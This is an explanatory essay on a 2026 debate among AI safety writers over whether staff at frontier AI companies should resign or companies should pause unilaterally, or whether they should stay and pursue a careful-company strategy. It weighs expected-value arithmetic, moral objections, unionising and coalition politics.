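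The two plans need different preparations. A global pause needs public concern, informed politicians and verification technology, which would let countries check that nobody is secretly training a more powerful model. Plan C needs companies whose leaders and staff worry about alignment and know how to work on it. Alexander expects these companies to use a series of fairly ordinary fixes until AI systems can take over the alignment research. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this would fail because the systems would miss something essential, and developers would have to succeed on the first try.

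### Why Alexander opposes stopping alone

Alexander describes SURA as three demands. Careful companies must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. Careful employees must quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, and regardless of how their employer compares with its rivals. Careful countries must ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others carry on.

Alexander objects that people who meet these demands give up their influence over what happens next. If Anthropic closed and every worried researcher left OpenAI, companies that cared less about alignment would presumably build superintelligence instead. He thinks a global pause is the best outcome but unlikely, so he expects much of humanity's chance of survival to come from Plan C. He wants people to campaign for a pause while preparing for the race. He also argues that SURA would make a global pause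 less likely.

Mowshowitz accepts that much of the hope lies outside Plan A, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that SURA would damage Plan C if everyone followed it, but he doubts that a few more resignations would, and he expects reasonable forms of the strategy to help both plans. He denies Alexander's claim that rationalists and effective altruists had reached a consensus in favour of SURA. He says that even a weak version is a minority position and the full one is rare.

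*A frontier AI company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a company could do far more safety research if it gave all its resources to it. Its staff could study existing models and make deals with other companies for access to newer ones. The proposal conflicts with Dario Amodei's view that researchers learn much more about controlling AI from the most capable models, but it is at least a plan for what a company would do after it stopped racing.

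Geoffrey Irving, who puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, thinks Alexander attacked a strawman. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that a company stop its frontier training and resume it if others do not follow. During the pause, its researchers would work on alignment and products instead of losing their jobs. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else. It could then adapt the definition as others joined.

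Irving also disputes that a promise to pause if others do must be easier to get than an actual pause. A company that makes such a promise has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have met the condition, and companies don't usually act on such evidence. Anthropic's experience with its scaling policy supports him, since ambiguous test results were one reason the company dropped its pledge.

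Four weeks after Irving's post, Anthropic announced a delay of its next training run. The delay differed from Irving's plan in that its length did not depend on what rivals did. But it shows that a company can stop some of its work on its own without leaving the race, an option that is easy to miss when the choice is between SURA and Plan C.

### How the chance of winning the race changes the answer

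The value of a resignation depends on what would happen without a pause. In an invented example, a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 95% chance of ending well. Without a pause, the race ends well with probability *s*.

Suppose a wave of resignations lowers the race's chance of success by one percentage point, to *s*. The race happens 90% of the time, so this costs 0.9 points of humanity's overall chance. The resignations also make a pause more likely. Each point they add to its probability gains 0.95 − *s* points overall, because a pause is that much safer than a race. To be worthwhile, they must therefore raise the chance of a pause by more than

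0.9 / (0.95 − *s*) percentage points.

| Chance that the race ends well | Points the resignations must add to the chance of a pause |
|---|---|
| 90% | 18 |
| 75% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 1.1 |

If the resignations add two points to the chance of a pause, someone who gives the race a 75% chance of going well should think they lower humanity's overall chance by half a point. Someone who gives it 10% should think they raise it by 0.8 points. The first person has good reason to call the resignations reckless, and the second to call them plainly right, even though both want a pause and agree about how the resignations affect it. One person's departure would have a far smaller effect, but whether it helps or hurts depends only on the ratio between the gain and the harm.

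Alexander's own estimates put him near the 75% row. He told Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, that his overall chance of doom is 25%. If he accepted the example's figures for a pause, the race would have to end well about 73% of the time, and the resignations would have to add about four percentage points. He also said that a really good version of Plan C has at least a 90% chance of working, but he had reasoned that its risk should be a little less than half his overall 25%, which would put its chance of success slightly below 90%.

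He considers a really good Plan C much better than what he expects to happen, so the 18 points in the top row overstate his case against resigning. They help explain why he would want to protect such a plan if companies were carrying it out. By his estimates, a global pause would be only slightly safer than that plan.

Habryka found the 90% hard to believe. In the exchange Mowshowitz reproduces, he called it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment alone with a lead of 6 to 12 months. The lead might also be shorter. By Amodei's estimates, a careful company might have only a few months if it had to stay ahead of a careless American rival and not just Chinese developers.

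The race's chance of success depends on more than alignment. Mowshowitz thinks someone could reasonably put the chance of doom at 90% or more without sharing Yudkowsky's view of the technical problem. The companies might carry out a workable method badly, or they might align their systems and still cause disaster because nobody has a good plan for what to do with aligned systems. He is uncertain whether alignment under Plan C is nearly hopeless or difficult but achievable.

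The decision also depends on how likely a pause is. If the chance of a pause rises from 10% to 50%, the chance of a race falls to 50%, and the figure in the 75% row falls from 4.5 points to 2.5. Someone could therefore sensibly stay at a company while a pause seems unlikely and resign when governments begin to negotiate one, without changing their view of how hard alignment is.

All this assumes that the resignations make the race more dangerous. Mowshowitz isn't sure that they would, and Irving designed his pause so that a company could return to the race. If the added danger is close to zero, even a small increase in the chance of a pause is enough, and people at 75% and 10% can support the same act. Alexander thinks SURA could make a pause less likely, so he would see no benefit to weigh against the danger. People who agree on how hard alignment is can therefore disagree about whether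 someone should resign.

### Whether building it is wrong in itself

Some critics do not think the decision should rest on such calculations. Mowshowitz says that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should, as a first step, stop. He thinks racing to superintelligence is wrong in itself, though he allows that a strong enough case about the consequences might justify it. He rejects the defence that somebody else would build it anyway, because people can use that excuse for almost anything.

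Buterin objects to Plan C on different moral grounds. Alexander had argued for years that people should prefer methods that work better for those who are right, such as honest debate, over methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Anyone who thinks well of themselves can use "we are the good guys" as a reason to race ahead. Buterin sees little practical difference between Plan C and openly nationalist calls for America to win the race. He thinks the Bay Area's AI thinkers have moved from a "large-coalition" mentality to a "small-coalition" one.

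This makes a broad coalition harder to build, because someone in China, or at a company outside the trusted group, has little reason to support a plan that depends on keeping them behind. Plan C may still be their best hope if no pause comes and the careful company really is more careful, but they have to take that on trust.

Alexander answered Buterin that he had always put win-win agreements first. He accepts the risk that careful companies will fail to agree on a pause, but he doesn't think the side he considers better should surrender if negotiations fail. He compares a careful AI company to Ukraine, which he would not ask to lay down its arms, and to a country that keeps its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. He also supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils and stays on Twitter, which he hates, so that bad people don't dominate it.

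Pace offers other comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, two countries race to build enough nuclear weapons to threaten everyone with extinction, and one of them says it will use this power to disarm the other.

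The comparisons lead to different answers partly because they assume different things about how dangerous it would be for the better side to win. A Ukrainian victory would not kill everyone, so Alexander can treat the careful side's success as the good outcome. In Pace's nuclear example, either country could cause extinction. Anyone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible will find Pace's comparison more accurate, while someone who gives the careful company a 75% chance of success will find it unfair.

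Pace's Mexican and nuclear examples also put the reader in the position of a government that has already stopped one side and can act against the other. An engineer at Anthropic can only withdraw from one side. Pace's last example is closer to the engineer's situation. It describes an employee whose company used to work on AI safety and now builds a doomsday device because it considers its own people more upstanding than a rival's.

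Plan C also relies on the careful company to act well even when that goes against its interests. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin reports that Anthropic quietly circulated a draft federal bill that would have made it very hard for the government to stop dangerous training. The government would have had to prove an imminent risk in a federal court in Washington, and each order would have expired after 45 days. A company's position can change, and Amodei's November outline gave regulators more power. But someone deciding whether to stay at Anthropic because of Plan C has to judge how the company would behave under more pressure than it has yet faced.

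### What a resignation can do

The best-known resignation of the period was Jacob Coxon's, in early September. Coxon had worked on pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. In his view, both companies were behaving irresponsibly, and he charged the industry with "gambling with our lives", as Sharma and Monalisa report in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* Researchers still at Anthropic publicly echoed parts of his concern.

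The journalist Matthew Yglesias didn't think much of the news of the departure at first, but he wrote in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.* (2026) that it became a huge national story after the Hugging Face hack. This supports the claim that resignations draw attention, but the timing makes it a poor guide to what the next resignation would achieve. One in a quieter month, or the twentieth in a row, might get much less coverage.

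Amodei called for slower development within days of Coxon's resignation, but he gave other reasons, so it is hard to say whether the resignation influenced him. Coxon's leaving probably did little harm to Plan C, because Coxon worked on making models more capable. Plan C would lose someone it needs if an alignment researcher left, and SURA, as Alexander defines it, has no exception for alignment researchers.

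Employees can also use the possibility of leaving as leverage while they stay. Wiblin argues that companies fear their staff will conclude that they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep talented people. He wants employees to object loudly from inside and sometimes to quit in public. The threat of leaving stays credible only if some people do leave, so departures may give those who stay more influence.

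Alexander's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* (2026), which followed the dispute, suggests that staff organise. American law protects workers who act together over their working conditions, even if there are only two of them and no recognised union. The automation of AI research would count as a working condition because it threatens researchers' own jobs. Staff could also strike over other safety issues, but without legal protection against dismissal. Alexander thinks this would matter little to researchers who are very hard to replace.

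The proposal could also reduce a company's fear that rivals will overtake it if it stops. Suppose OpenAI asked its researchers to build a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor, because Anthropic would otherwise build one first. The researchers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike over the same design. If both groups refused to build it, neither company would have to fear that the other would build one first. Companies outside the deal, such as Meta, could still go ahead. Alexander also admits that the deal might be on the edge of what the law allows. He thinks staff should organise soon, because AI could begin to replace them as early as 2027.

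For people who prefer to leave or report wrongdoing, Alexander recommends Psst, a non-profit that gives legal advice to technology workers. Its lawyers can help someone win a concession by threatening to quit, or leave in a way that attracts attention, as Coxon did. Alexander said the argument had not resolved the dispute but had put him in touch with organisers on both sides.

### Why the two groups drift apart

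A year earlier, a self-described alignment pessimist wrote *Plan 1 and Plan 2* (2025) to keep a similar dispute from becoming a split. It replied to Max Tegmark's division of the AI safety community into two camps. Plan 1 is to get international agreement to stop the race and build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues. People who expect the race to go very badly tend to choose Plan 1, while those who think a little safety work would be enough, or at least easier than a treaty, tend to choose Plan 2.

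The pessimist argued that the two plans are compatible, and that each is worth pursuing in case the other fails. In this account, sincere supporters of Plan 2 often share workplaces and friends with people who want status and have persuaded themselves that their own company must get there first. The sincere supporters gradually pick up these people's reluctance to support a pause. Asking everyone to pick a side makes this worse, because it pushes moderates closer to ambitious colleagues and away from pessimists who share their goal.

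Readers disagreed about how much of the split comes from bias. One listed bad reasons that could draw people to Plan 2, including wealth, the wish to feel important and the fear of looking strange to friends. But the same reader had also explained the pessimists' case step by step to people who understood it and still did not accept parts of it. Some of them doubted that AI would improve in a sudden jump. Others thought developers could train a system to accept correction and then stop training it before it became too capable. Another reader replied that people who claim expertise and build AI based on such doubts should have to defend them in public against strong criticism.

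One reader saw the conflict that Alexander would later describe. Someone who has given up on stopping the race has a reason to want the more careful company to go faster, and people trying to stop the race can hardly support that. The pessimist's argument is stronger for some actions than others. A researcher at Anthropic who signs a call for an international pause barely weakens Plan 2, but one who resigns may weaken it considerably.

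The pessimist also believed that Plan 2 received far more money, so even someone with more hope for Plan 2 might think an extra dollar would do more good for Plan 1. A reader added that people should consider how neglected a plan is as well as how likely it is to work. This argument also supports some safety work inside companies if everyone else is campaigning for a treaty.

### What both sides can do together

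Alexander and his critics can still campaign together for a global pause and support verification technology. A treaty would need that technology, and so would the late pause in Plan C, because each careful company would want to know that the others had stopped. The tools that more than a thousand AI company employees requested in July serve the same purpose.

They can also ask companies to promise a mutual pause. In March 2026 StopTheRace.ai organised a protest outside AI company offices to demand that each company stop AI research if every other company in the world agreed to do the same. In his blog post *Open Thread 424*, Alexander called the request reasonable but very unlikely to succeed. He reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had informally agreed to something similar in principle, and that Anthropic had expressed interest without committing. The promise hardly interferes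 with Plan C, because a company that makes it can keep racing until everyone stops.

A careful company can't both shut down and keep the lead that Plan C depends on, but it can try a limited pause like Irving's. The American government faces a similar choice between stopping alone and trying to stay ahead of China. Habryka would risk war to stop a foreign laboratory from building superintelligence. Alexander thinks that case would arise in only a small fraction of possible futures, those in which the American government is very worried about alignment and China's is not.

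Individuals can divide the work, with some leaving to raise the alarm and others staying to do research or organise their colleagues. This becomes harder if those who leave publicly say that staying is wrong, because Plan C depends on careful people continuing to apply for jobs at the AI companies. A career adviser who wants a pause still has to decide what to tell a young alignment researcher with an offer from Anthropic, and that advice depends heavily on how well the adviser thinks the race would go.
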